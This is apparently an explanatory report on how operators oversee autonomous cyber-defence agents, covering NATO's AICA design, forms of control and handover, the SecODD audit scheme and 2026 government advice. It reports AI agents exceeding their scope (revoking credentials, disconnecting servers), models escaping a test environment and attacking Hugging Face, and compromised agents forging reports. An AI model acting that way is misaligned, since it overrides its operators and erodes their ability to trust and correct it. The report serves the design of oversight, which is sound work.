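# How human operators oversee autonomous cyber-defence agents: reports, judgements of trustworthiness and decisions to update

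## The agent, the operations team and the link between them

A cyber-defence agent is software that runs on a computer system, watches it for signs of attack, and plans and carries out a response, largely without human instruction. Older security tools can take simple actions, as when an antivirus program quarantines a file or a firewall drops a connection, but they leave people the harder work of finding out what an intruder has done, stopping the intruder in several steps and getting the system running again. A cyber-defence agent does that work itself. Its operators are a remote team who deploy, monitor and adjust it. They see it mostly through a communication link and have to use the information that arrives over that link to decide how far to rely on it.

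Much of the thinking about this arrangement comes from NATO. In 2016 it set up a research group, IST-152, which produced a design called the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes the parts such an agent would need and the requirements it would have to meet. A revised edition followed in September 2019. An international working group then continued the work, and *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) briefly explains the whole idea, including the operators' role.

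AICA finds and fights malware (hostile software) that is already inside military systems. Its designers assume that malware will get in sooner or later, so they do not expect the agent to keep intruders out. It also does not search friendly software for flaws to patch.

### An attack on an unmanned vehicle

Kott and colleagues trace an attack on an unmanned military vehicle with several computers on board. The vehicle management system steers it, the battle management system handles its orders and sends out its status, and the communication system runs its radios. An internal network connects these systems, and each has its own agent.

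The vehicle is idle for maintenance. Someone has loaded malware onto the maintenance equipment, and when technicians plug the equipment in, the malware spreads to the vehicle management system. The agent there logs the session's file transfers and configuration changes. Once the technicians unplug the equipment, the malware starts probing the network for the battle management system. Nobody had scheduled a scan, so the agent puts the agents on the other computers on alert and warns its own host. The host starts diagnostics, and a notice goes to the command node. This is a remote station, staffed or automated, that exchanges reports and orders with the agents.

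The malware detects the diagnostics and moves into the battle management system, where it alters a configuration file. The agent on that computer sees a change outside any maintenance period and sends another notice. An agent at the command node detects the rising number of alerts and sends status queries back to the vehicle. The agent on the communication system has already told its host to accept no configuration changes without special privileges, so the malware fails to take over the radio. The agents then isolate their computers and begin recovery, and the maintenance team uses the logs to identify the likely source.

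The first warning left the vehicle through the battle management system and the radio, the two computers the malware targeted next. A slightly faster attacker might have held back or rewritten that warning. Kott and colleagues also acknowledge that their vehicle was lucky because the attack came before it set off. During a mission, the agents might have to keep the vehicle operating with some systems impaired, or repair it with almost no human help.

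The reference architecture divides what the agents do into five functions:

- **Sensing and world state identification:** the agent gathers data about the system and about itself and compares them with known patterns to spot trouble, such as the unscheduled scan.
- **Planning and action selection:** it draws up possible responses and chooses among them in the light of its goals and the constraints on it.
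- **Action execution:** it carries out the chosen plan, checks whether each step worked and had the intended effect, and adjusts the rest.
- **Collaboration and negotiation:** it exchanges information with other agents, the command node or a human operator, and works out shared conclusions with them.
- **Learning:** it uses its experience to get better at everything else.

Kott and colleagues do not list reporting to people as a separate function. They include it under collaboration and negotiation, as one of several kinds of exchange, and leave both the exchange protocol and the mechanism for raising alarms to later research. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) also gives a simpler list, in which reporting the agent's actions to human operators is a separate fifth function, after monitoring, detecting, planning and executing.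 This is closer to what an operations team would care about, but neither document covers in much detail what a report should contain.

### Why the agent acts alone

People with the skills to fight malware are scarce. An unmanned vehicle has no security expert on board, and the soldiers in a crewed one have neither the training nor the time to do this work. Remote experts could do some of it, but Kott expects the number of systems that need defending to grow well beyond the number of people who could defend them.

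Attacks are also fast. An intruder who controls a moving vehicle can do fatal damage before a response team has read the first alert, and Kott says an onboard agent needs to respond in seconds or less.

The link to the remote team may also fail, and in a war it often will. An enemy can jam it, or the vehicle's own side may order radio silence to keep the vehicle hidden. Malware on board can also cut the link or forge messages sent over it, which Kott counts among the first things a sophisticated attacker may do. In his overview, he therefore assumes that a vehicle with malware on board has generally lost trustworthy communication with its operators. This assumption is pessimistic but sensible for a designer, because a link that the defence depends on is an obvious target.

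To remove malware, an agent acting alone may have to delete software, quarantine data or stop running processes, and Kott accepts that it may sometimes break the computer it is defending. The designers confine destructive actions to the agent's own host and subject them to rules of engagement, but they do not claim that this removes the danger. They argue that the harm an agent might do has to be weighed against the losses if nothing acts at all. That argument has some force on a battlefield, but it also depends on how often the particular agent errs and how much loss it prevents, which the operators are best placed to find out.

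### What the operators are for

Kott describes the operators as the staff of a remote operations centre who "deploy, monitor and control" the agent as far as the communication channels allow. When they ask and conditions permit, the agent reports its situation, its activities and related data. The operators use these reports to infer whether the agent is trustworthy, measure how effective it is and determine whether it needs updates.

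Operators judge an agent's trustworthiness separately from its effectiveness. An agent is trustworthy if it is intact, reports honestly and keeps within its orders. After the attack on the vehicle, the operators would want to know whether the malware had also tampered with the agent on the vehicle management system, where the malware first settled. Effectiveness is how much better the vehicle fares with the agent than without it, and an honest agent can still be ineffective. An update is any change the operators make to the agent's code, model, knowledge, or goals and rules, for instance to teach it about malware it failed to recognise. Trust, as distinct from trustworthiness, is the operators' willingness to rely on the agent. Kott expects it to grow slowly, over many events, as they watch what the agent does and work out why.

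The 2019 reference architecture contains the provisions that this role depends on. In simplified form:

- A human controller can observe, direct and modify the agent's actions when the need arises and circumstances permit.
- The agent reports, whenever requested, data from which the controller can make inferences about its trustworthiness.
- The command node can update the agent's software.
- The agent works effectively when communications are limited or unavailable, and without outside support when necessary.

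The 2019 reporting requirement mentioned only trustworthiness; Kott's 2023 account adds effectiveness and updates. In the later account, the agent reports on request when conditions permit, whereas the original agent "shall" report whenever requested. The added condition is realistic because the last item on the list conflicts with the others. Kott and colleagues say that remote control will often be impossible, so an operations team has to plan for periods when it can neither see the agent nor correct it.

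The need for stealth makes this harder. Malware that detects the agent will try to destroy it, so the designers want the agent to stay hidden and its communication channels to be as covert as possible. The malware might notice any message the agent sends, so an operator who demands frequent reports learns more about the agent but may also help the enemy find it.

If malware takes over the agent, it can also write the agent's reports, so operators cannot tell from a reassuring report alone whether the agent has been compromised. They therefore need evidence that the agent did not produce, such as logs kept on another machine or signed measurements of the software running on the vehicle.

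Kott considers a competent remote centre the more capable defender whenever it can reach the vehicle, and he does not intend the agent to replace it. He wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility back and forth between the two so that they do not interfere with each other.

### The isolated platform and the connected centre

The vehicle is an extreme case. Most people who work with defensive software today sit in a security operations centre, where analysts watch alerts from across a company's or ministry's network. This is close to what Kott calls conventional centralised defence, in which sensors on many machines send data to one place, where powerful tools and human experts look for intruders and start the response remotely.

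For oversight, the two settings differ mainly in what the operator can check and when. In a well-connected centre, an analyst can compare an agent's account of an incident with logs from other machines, ask it for more detail, and approve or refuse a step before it happens. If the agent wrecks a server, colleagues can usually restore it. The operator of the isolated vehicle may learn of a decision hours after the agent acted on it, and mainly from the agent's own record. Applying findings about human supervision in a connected centre to the vehicle therefore requires further argument.

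The connected centre also has the problem of speed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute in London give the example of HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers just before its invasion in February 2022. Engineers analysed it and published the means to recognise it within hours, but a month later it was still disabling machines in Ukraine. The response was slower than the detection, and a good link does not speed up a response that has to wait for people.

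### How much autonomy defenders have granted

In 2019 Théron and Kott reported that the NATO group did not expect AICA to be available for daily military use for 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 at the earliest. The CSET and Turing Institute researchers, who interviewed 23 specialists some time after the 2022 invasion, found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use. They mainly studied agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated networks. In his 2023 overview, Kott mentions a working prototype, AICAproto21, which could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action. This work is now dated because the field has since moved to agents built on large language models, which can read logs, call tools and write code with little special training.

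*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025; since revised) covers 274 papers on these newer agents and grades their autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, the system only recommends. At level 1, it acts as a copilot for a human. At level 2, it runs parts of a job but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The grade describes how much authority the designers give a system, so the same language model can be at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another.

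On this scale, attackers' tools are ahead of defenders'. Shahriar and colleagues find that few defensive agents run end to end without human approval, and that those allowed to act are usually limited to low-risk tasks such as handling alerts. They attribute this more to caution about operational risk and a wish for explanations than to a lack of ability. That is probably right for much routine work, but it may overstate the agents' ability on the hardest tasks, since they also cite a 2026 benchmark on which leading models did badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints.

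Published research is an imperfect guide to what organisations run. The most direct evidence in the survey is a 2025 study of working security operations centres by Singh and colleagues, which found that language models mostly assisted analysts and seldom made the decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so practice may have changed.

In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for a national defence using AI agents at machine speed. SecurityWeek reported that GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave details of the plan, called Cyber Shield, on 7 July. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks, within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the NCSC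 wants agents that are reliable and explainable enough that users will let them make significant changes in real time. It also wants them to remain under the authority of individual organisations, or to join national operations such as blocking malicious web domains everywhere at once.

Most of this is still a plan. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* says the agents are to identify vulnerabilities and threats first and progress to automated repair later. The government gave Cyber Shield £60 million in October 2026, including a £25 million fund for British companies. But ministers did not say when the tools would go live or how far they would act without human oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*.

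Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits two pilots of frontier AI with helping to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems, and with detecting possible threats. This early work is useful, but AICA's designers left the search for vulnerabilities out of their agent's job, so an operator can learn little from the figure about how an agent would behave alone against a live intruder.

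Practitioners' doubts about Cyber Shield are mostly about the organisations that would have to use it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, and the NCSC's own deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, conceded "significant delivery challenges". In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can, and cites Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender who wants an agent to shut down an infected server also needs the consent of everyone who depends on it.

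## What operators can control, and when they should step in

People who depend on a server can consent to its shutdown in more than one way. They can approve each shutdown as the agent proposes it, or they can settle on a rule beforehand and let the agent apply it. An operations team has the same choice for everything else the agent does. Its control takes five forms:

- **Observing:** the operator sees what the agent is doing, or what it did earlier, and changes nothing.
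- **Approving:** the agent proposes an action and waits. It acts only if the operator agrees.
- **Vetoing:** the agent announces an action and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time.
- **Redirecting:** the operator gives a running agent a different task or method, such as watching an intruder instead of cutting the intruder off.
- **Taking over:** the operator suspends some or all of the agent's authority and does the work instead.

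Approving and vetoing are easy to confuse because they give the same result when the operator answers promptly. If the operator doesn't answer, the agent can proceed under a veto but not under approval. The choice between them may therefore determine what the agent does on a vehicle whose radio an enemy can jam.

Security agencies usually describe human control in terms of a loop. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the British agency distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, people watch and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent runs without human review. Approving is therefore a form of in-the-loop control, while vetoing, redirecting and taking over are forms of on-the-loop control. Observing alone is harder to place, because an operator who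 reads the log the next morning reviews the agent's work but can no longer stop any of it.

These labels suit single actions better than whole agents. An agent might block a web address without asking but need approval to delete a database. The label can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as when an enemy jams the radio and a human who was on the loop ends up out of the loop.

### A question from the agent

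Kott and colleagues describe how an AICA agent would consult the command node, using the example of an application that starts to behave suspiciously in a sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted software).

1. The agent detects that it needs a decision from the command node.
2. It sends a question, such as whether to delete the application or do something else.
3. The command node may send back an authenticated order, meaning one whose origin the agent can verify. Suppose the order is to uninstall the application.
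4. The agent checks whether it can obey, for instance whether it has the necessary permissions.
5. It answers "will do", or "cannot do" with the reason.
6. If it can obey, it makes a plan and carries it out. The planning includes checking what other software depends on the application and how to conceal the work.
7. It reports success, or reports failure with an explanation.

If no reply comes at step 3, the agent decides for itself.

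The command node has more authority than other agents. An agent that gets a warning from a neighbouring agent may finish its own work first, ask for a favour in return or ignore the warning. It can decline an order from the command node only if it explains why it cannot comply.

Kott and colleagues set no time limit for the operator's reply and do not explain what the agent should do with an order that arrives after it has acted. If no reply comes, the agent decides alone, whatever the action. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore make it act without the operator, and might do so after working out how to provoke it into shutting down a healthy computer. An operations team could reduce this risk by setting a separate fallback for each kind of action, so that without a reply the agent might quarantine a file but leave a disk alone.

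The agent also checks what depends on the application too late, after the operator has approved the removal and the agent has answered "will do". The operator therefore approves the removal without knowing whether it will take down an essential service, and the exchange has no step for going back to the operator if the check finds a problem. Checking dependencies before sending the question would fix this. It would take longer but would add no messages for the malware to notice.

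Operators rely on the agent to recognise when it needs a decision from them, and it won't ask for one if it mistakes a dangerous action for a routine one.

### Kott's argument against real-time intervention

The exchange assumes that a human decision is sometimes worth waiting for. Kott is doubtful. He considers a human-agent team in which the person steps in when needed, and concludes that it is unlikely to work well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

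- Events in a cyberattack happen too quickly for people to follow.
- The agent understands those events better than a person does, because people cannot absorb so much information in so little time.
- A person who interferes with the agent's decisions will therefore tend to do harm.
- Operators should instead influence the agent deliberately, by changing its goals, decision criteria and constraints or by giving it more examples to learn from.

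Kott compares the agent to a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, grabbing the wheel is a bad idea, because the passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than the driving system. Kott thinks human intervention is even less likely to help in cyber-defence, because engineers designed cars for human drivers but designed almost nothing in computer networks to suit human perception.

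He makes a similar case in his summary of the risk-management chapter in the same 2023 book on AICA. Intervening during an operation may increase the harm, so people should shape the agent before it chooses a course of action. They can label its training data, choose its learning algorithm or write rules that limit what it may do.

Operators can do harm by stepping in when they don't know why an agent acted. Suppose an agent has closed one of an intruder's two routes out of a network and is about to close the other. An operator who hasn't been told what the first closure was for sees that it has broken a service and reopens the route. This fixes the service but lets the intruder escape. Requiring approval can also do harm. If an agent could stop a data theft in a fraction of a second, making it wait for an analyst has the same effect as switching it off.

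#### Do cyber events outpace people?

Some attacks happen too fast for a human to approve the response. For example, an operator in a remote centre can't do so in the second before a hijacked vehicle crashes. But many intrusions last for weeks, while the intruder explores the network and copies data without breaking anything. In Kott and colleagues' example, the malware came aboard while the vehicle was idle for maintenance, with technicians nearby.

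A slow attack can also include fast steps. An agent that has watched an intruder for three days can usually wait ten minutes for permission to remove the intruder's tools, but not if the intruder starts deleting files in that time. So the speed of attacks is a good reason to let agents act alone when a step is urgent, but not in every case.

Someone defending Kott's view could reply that attacks are getting faster. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points to an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which its Claude model carried out most of the attack with little human direction. Defenders now have to respond as fast as a language model produces text. This will probably reduce the number of decisions that can wait, but some still will, because attackers who want to stay hidden have reasons to go slowly.

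#### Does the agent understand events better?

The agent probably understands the situation better than a remote centre when there are only a few seconds to act, but this may not hold over an hour. Kott describes a competent remote centre as a more capable defender than the agent. The centre has better tools and more expertise but needs time to use them, so the agent's advantage in understanding shrinks as the time available grows.

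The agent also cannot understand what it has no data about. An operator may know things that network traffic doesn't show, such as that the vehicle is on its way to collect wounded soldiers, or that colleagues are about to move thousands of files for a legitimate reason. The operations team can load some of this information before a mission. If plans change, the operator can send the agent the new information and let it decide. This is a much milder intervention than overriding the agent, and Kott's argument hardly applies to it.

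The agent's training also matters. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that many defensive agents learned in simulations that gave them complete information about the network. Real defenders have partial and delayed information. An agent built on a language model is less tied to one simulated network, though it can still misread an unfamiliar network.

#### Does interference tend to do harm?

In the car example, two drivers compete for one steering wheel in the same second. Refusing permission to delete a database is a different kind of intervention. A mistaken refusal lets the malware survive for longer, while the data may be lost permanently if the deletion is a mistake.

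A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's proposed action is a mistake, $q$ the chance that the operator would catch the mistake, and $H$ the harm it would do. Let $D$ be the average cost of asking, including the delay and the occasions when the operator wrongly refuses. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,q\,H > D.$$

Suppose that 1 in 50 of the agent's deletions is a mistake, that the operator would catch half of these mistakes, and that each mistake does 1,000 units of harm. Asking the operator then prevents an average of 10 units of harm per deletion, so it makes sense if asking itself does less than 10 units of harm. Kott in effect argues that $q$, the chance that the operator catches a mistake, is small and that $D$, the harm done by asking, is large. He is probably right during a fast attack, and $q$ is smaller still when tired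 operators approve everything. But $H$, the harm done by a mistake, may be large enough to justify asking anyway if nobody can undo the action.

Nobody can work this out in the middle of an attack, so the team would have to do it beforehand for each kind of action, which supports Kott's preference for deliberate control. He allows for exceptional cases in which, for safety reasons, an agent may have to contact a remote controller, enter a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. In his preview of the book's chapter on human interaction, operators approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit. His position is most convincing as a warning against improvised overrides of a fast response already under way, though he states it more broadly.

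Kott's alternative is for operators to update the agent's goals and constraints while it keeps running. But if a change takes effect in the middle of an incident, the agent may drop a half-finished plan, and the operator has intervened in real time after all. It would be safer for the agent to adopt new rules between incidents, or at a point in its plan where stopping does no damage.

### Handing control over and back

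Kott expects that the remote centre will sometimes have to take over completely because the agent, whose abilities are limited, cannot handle the malware. He does not specify the handover protocol he asks for, or the second protocol that would coordinate the centre and the agent when they work at the same time.

Without coordination, the agent and the remote team can interfere with each other. The agent might block the account the team is using to log in. The team might delete a malicious file that the agent had left in place to watch the intruder. The agent might also mistake the team for an attacker. In the vehicle example, it raised the alarm because it detected an unscheduled network scan, and a scan by a remote expert who hadn't notified the agent would look much the same.

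To avoid this, a handover message would have to list the actions in progress, the connections or accounts that the side handing over has blocked and why, and the parts of the system that the side taking over is now responsible for. For instance, the centre might take over the radio computer while the agent goes on defending the steering.

The link may also fail during the handover, so that each side acts as if the other is in charge. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can rule this out. A partial remedy is to give the centre control for a fixed period, say five minutes, which it must keep renewing. If the renewals stop, both sides can use their own clocks to tell when control returns to the agent. An enemy can still force that return by jamming the link, but the vehicle will still have a defender.

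This works only if the agent cooperates. If malware has taken over, the centre needs a way to disable the agent without going through it.

### SecODD: deciding the limits in advance

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, October 2026) proposes a way to write down what an agent may do and when people must be able to stop it. The method is meant for security operations centres. The idea comes from the regulation of self-driving cars, where an "operational design domain" is the set of conditions under which a car may drive itself.

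Their version defines the agent's authorised scope along four dimensions: the type of asset ($\mathcal{A}$), the time window ($\mathcal{T}$), the sensitivity of the data ($\mathcal{D}$) and the response ($\mathcal{P}$). The scope is a subset of all their possible combinations:

$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{P}.$$

Permission depends on both the action and its target, so the agent may be free to isolate a test machine but need two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service. In Kang and colleagues' example, an agent without up-to-date information about planned maintenance can only make recommendations. An additional rule can temporarily expand what the agent may do. For example, it might let the agent isolate a production machine that is normally off limits if there are strong signs of ransomware and fresh signed proof that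 the software is intact.

The agent is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions | Approve each action |
| Reversible automated | Take actions that it can undo within a set time | Override it if necessary |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that people have authorised in advance | Review every action afterwards |
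| Halt | Almost nothing | Suspend the agent and cut its authority to a minimum |

Kang and colleagues also want to measure whether intervention is possible. They use $P_{int}$ for the probability that a qualified person could override the agent before a set deadline, given the agent's control state and the time of day. A team would estimate this from records of how quickly operators acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel worked and who was on call. This is an improvement on declaring that a system has human oversight, because the same product could score well at noon and badly at three in the morning with one analyst on duty. However, $P_{int}$ doesn't measure whether the override would help, which is Kott's main worry.

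#### The four engineering requirements

- **Tamper-evident logging:** the agent must not be able to rewrite the record of what it saw, what it did and which software versions it used. After an incident, auditors measure how much of the required evidence is available.
- **Human intervention:** a qualified operator must be able both to understand an action and to override it within the time limit. The operator's screen has to show the affected systems, the likely consequences, the uncertainty and whether the action can be undone.
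- **Rollback and recovery:** the team must rehearse undoing each reversible action and have a fallback for each high-impact one. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses the authority to act until it passes a new test.
- **Safe halt:** operators must have at least two independent ways of halting the agent, and halting it must reduce its powers without opening new routes for an attacker.

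#### The audit matrix

After an incident, auditors answer four pass-or-fail questions. Was the action within the authorised scope? Is at least 95% of the required evidence available? Did 95% of overrides come within the time limit, with two people's approval on record for high-impact actions? Had the team rehearsed a rollback or fallback? Operators can change these default thresholds.

Kang and colleagues apply the matrix to two invented incidents. In one, an agent detects a critical server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server. The renaming was part of a migration the company had approved, and the disconnection leaves customers without a service. The scope check fails because the declared scope did not account for the migration. The other three checks pass.

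In the other incident, maintenance leaves clocks out of sync, so the one-time codes that staff use to log in stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. The scope check fails, and so does the check on human intervention, because the agent alerts people only after it acts. Kang and colleagues would take this power away from the agent and have it use milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

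The migration incident passes the check on human intervention even though customers lost their service, so a pass means only that someone could have stepped in. Kang and colleagues also treat the response as reversible, although it included freezing an account that software uses to reach other services. Elsewhere they cite freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. By that standard, the incident should have faced stricter checks. If the scheme's designers can classify one action in two ways, operators under commercial pressure are likely to do the same. The audit results also follow from the assumptions built into the stories, and no one has yet tested them with data from a working operations centre.

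The matrix feeds into a score for how much accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

$$L=\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{outside scope}]+\beta(1-P_{int})+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{due-care failure}].$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Policymakers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The due-care term covers seven conditions, including independent testing, prompt updates and incident reports within fixed deadlines, but meeting them gives no legal immunity.

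The scheme fits AICA's isolated vehicle badly. With no link, $P_{int}$ is close to zero, so the middle term is near its maximum even if the agent's action is sensible. Its makers could fairly answer that they designed it for operations centres, where a person can usually be reached. Anyone adapting it to the vehicle would have to give more weight to what the team authorised beforehand.

### What governments advised in 2026

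In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint advice on AI agents of all kinds, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. In AICA's exchange, by contrast, the agent detects when it needs to ask.

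The agencies want a human to approve any high-impact action in advance, as well as other actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. If an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the matter to a human. AICA's designers chose almost the opposite default, because on their battlefield there may be no human to consult and the malware would keep acting in the meantime. Each default suits its own setting but would be dangerous in the other.

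The joint advice goes further and recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would exclude AICA. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about defence. On 24 July, after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it said that agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It still advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses, keep approval points for risky actions and extend an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards grow.

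British advice is similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it. It considers an agent not ready if people cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents of unsanctioned agent activity, and formal guidance is still to come.

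Turner reports that, according to the August advice, ending an agent's program may not be enough to halt it, and operators may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying AI model. On an isolated vehicle, the model would have to run on board, so cutting the connection would not stop the agent. The vehicle would need a local shutdown mechanism that operators can trigger remotely or that works on a timer.

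Australia's government has set a firmer rule for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires a human in or on the loop, and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But Computer Weekly reports that the agents in Britain's Cyber Shield plan would not necessarily need human intervention. The plan would fit the NCSC's own advice most easily if people authorised a list of urgent and easily reversed actions in advance. The list could include blocking a malicious web address, but not wiping a server.

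#### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's research institute at West Point, suggest that governments are finding this hard because of a "control deficit", a widening gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's means of using them responsibly. The deficit has four parts, each of which worsens the next. Agents have technical weaknesses and opaque reasoning, so operators do not trust them. Organisations that do not trust agents delay deploying them, so governments have little experience on which to base rules. Attackers, who face no such delay, adopt the same technology and leave defenders less time to fix the original weaknesses.

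Opacity most directly affects an operator's decision to intervene. An operator who cannot tell why an agent disconnected a server cannot judge whether to reconnect it, so either choice is a guess. Even so, Dotterrer and colleagues do not conclude that a person must approve every action. They cite research suggesting that an AI system can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop, and that agents may avoid some mistakes people make under stress.

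Their account is based on three months of weekly discussions among the researchers, their reading, and the views of some anonymous experts. Their argument about how the four problems interact is plausible, but nobody has measured the cycle. The Australian advice to start small is a partial way out of the cycle, since organisations can gain experience with actions that do little harm when they go wrong. But even after an agent has successfully blocked a thousand suspicious web addresses, an operator has learned little about whether it should be allowed to disable a steering system.

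### A controller that a moving vehicle needs

Suppose an unmanned vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its agent finds malware on the steering controller. Isolating the controller from the vehicle's internal network would stop the malware from spreading, but would also block steering commands.

If the agent waits for approval, the malware may steer the vehicle off the road before the operator has read the request, but if the agent acts immediately, it may cause a crash itself. If it follows the advice to stop working when uncertain, the malware stays on the controller while the vehicle is still moving.

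Kang and colleagues give quarantining a single computer as an example of a reversible action, because an office team can lift the quarantine within minutes. Here the agent could restore the connection just as quickly, but nobody could undo a collision that happened in the meantime. Whether an action is reversible depends on what the computer is doing at the time, and a list of safe and dangerous commands would not account for this.

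It is better to divide the decision into steps before the mission. Engineers could give the agent a rule that it must not isolate the steering controller while the vehicle is moving, unless a backup has taken over. Until then, the agent could block the controller's other traffic, refuse changes to its configuration and stop the vehicle. Once the vehicle has stopped, the agent could isolate the controller. If the malware has already started steering, braking immediately may be the least bad option, provided the brakes do not depend on the infected controller.

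The rule needs a reliable measurement of speed. If the agent gets its reading from the infected controller, the malware can falsify the reading to show that the vehicle is stationary, causing the agent to cut the steering at full speed. A sensor that the controller cannot influence would have to confirm the reading.

People have to choose the priorities behind the rule. Stopping the vehicle may be right on an empty road but disastrous under enemy fire. A commander may also prefer losing the vehicle to risking a crash among nearby troops, and the agent cannot work out that preference from network traffic.

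If the link is working during the incident, the operator can still help by sending facts, such as the presence of people on the road ahead. Kott's argument is strong when the operator tries to steer the vehicle or reverse the isolation halfway through, but much weaker when the operator can see on a drone's camera that the vehicle is about to stop on a railway line, because the operator then has decisive information and may have several seconds to use it. The most useful control would then be a narrow order to keep moving for another 50 metres, which the agent can fit into its plan without handing over the rest of the defence.

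## What the agent should report

A report is any account that the agent sends to the operators about its state, actions or reasons. Most of the operators' control depends on these reports. For example, an operator can tell a braking vehicle to keep moving for another 50 metres only after learning that the agent is braking it. Kott lists the contents of reports only in general terms, so designers have to work out the details.

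Reports differ in the question they answer for the operator:

| Kind of report | The operator's question | Example from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Status message | Is the agent running, and in what condition? | The agent on the radio computer is active and has an hour of log storage left |
| Alert | Is something wrong? | Unscheduled network scan from the vehicle management system |
| Action record | What did the agent do, and what changed? | Restored a configuration file and blocked a connection |
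| Explanation | Why did it do that and not something else? | Isolating the whole computer would have stopped outgoing alerts |
| Request for a decision | What does the agent need from me, and by when? | Permission to wipe the vehicle management system; without a reply in ten minutes, the agent will leave it alone |

One message can combine several kinds of report, but one kind can't replace another. In the attack that Kott and colleagues describe, the notice sent from the vehicle warned only that the vehicle's operational readiness might have declined. It didn't mention the scan or the altered file. If a single alert had named the scan and its source, the command node might not have needed to query the vehicle.

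### What belongs in an action record

Operators use action records to judge whether the agent kept to its orders, whether it helped and whether it needs an update. For this they need to know:

- **What the agent observed**, and where each observation came from. Otherwise they can't tell bad reasoning from bad data.
- **How confident it was**, and how it arrived at the figure.
- **Which options it weighed**, including doing nothing.
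- **What it did, to what, and under which rule.** "Blocked a connection" is too vague if there are forty connections.
- **What changed**, as a comparison of the system before and after.
- **What failed**, including steps that worked only in part.
- **What can be undone**, how quickly and at what cost.
- **Which versions** of the agent's software, model, knowledge and rules were running. A mistake may come from a list of known malware that the team has since replaced, in which case no further update is necessary.

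Two recent proposals cover most of this list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) defines a record with eight parts: the action the agent proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, the effects, the information used, the code versions and any other agent that delegated the task. Separating the proposed action from what ran helps the team decide what to fix. If the agent proposed to block one address and a faulty tool blocked a thousand, the team should repair the tool. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. It also has no field for confidence, rejected options or whether the action can be undone.

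Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, fills most of those gaps by saying that an agent should preserve its inputs and assumptions, the tools and tests it used, the alternatives it rejected, its uncertainty and the authority it exercised. Dykstra also warns that the confidence AI systems express has little to do with how reliable they are. A report of "93% confident" is therefore of little use unless the team knows how often the agent has been right at that level of confidence.

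### A good record and a poor one

The following record is fictional. It comes from the agent on the vehicle's battle management system, shortly after the malware arrives there.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 412, battle management agent, 10:42:07 |
| Observed | At 10:42:01 a new process altered the radio-routing file. It had started two seconds after a connection from the vehicle management system. No maintenance session was open. |
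| Confidence | 93% that the change is hostile. In tests, 88 of 100 alarms at this level were correct. |
| Options | Watch only: rejected, because the file controls where alerts go. Isolate the whole computer: rejected, because this would stop all alerts. Restore the file and block the connection: chosen. |
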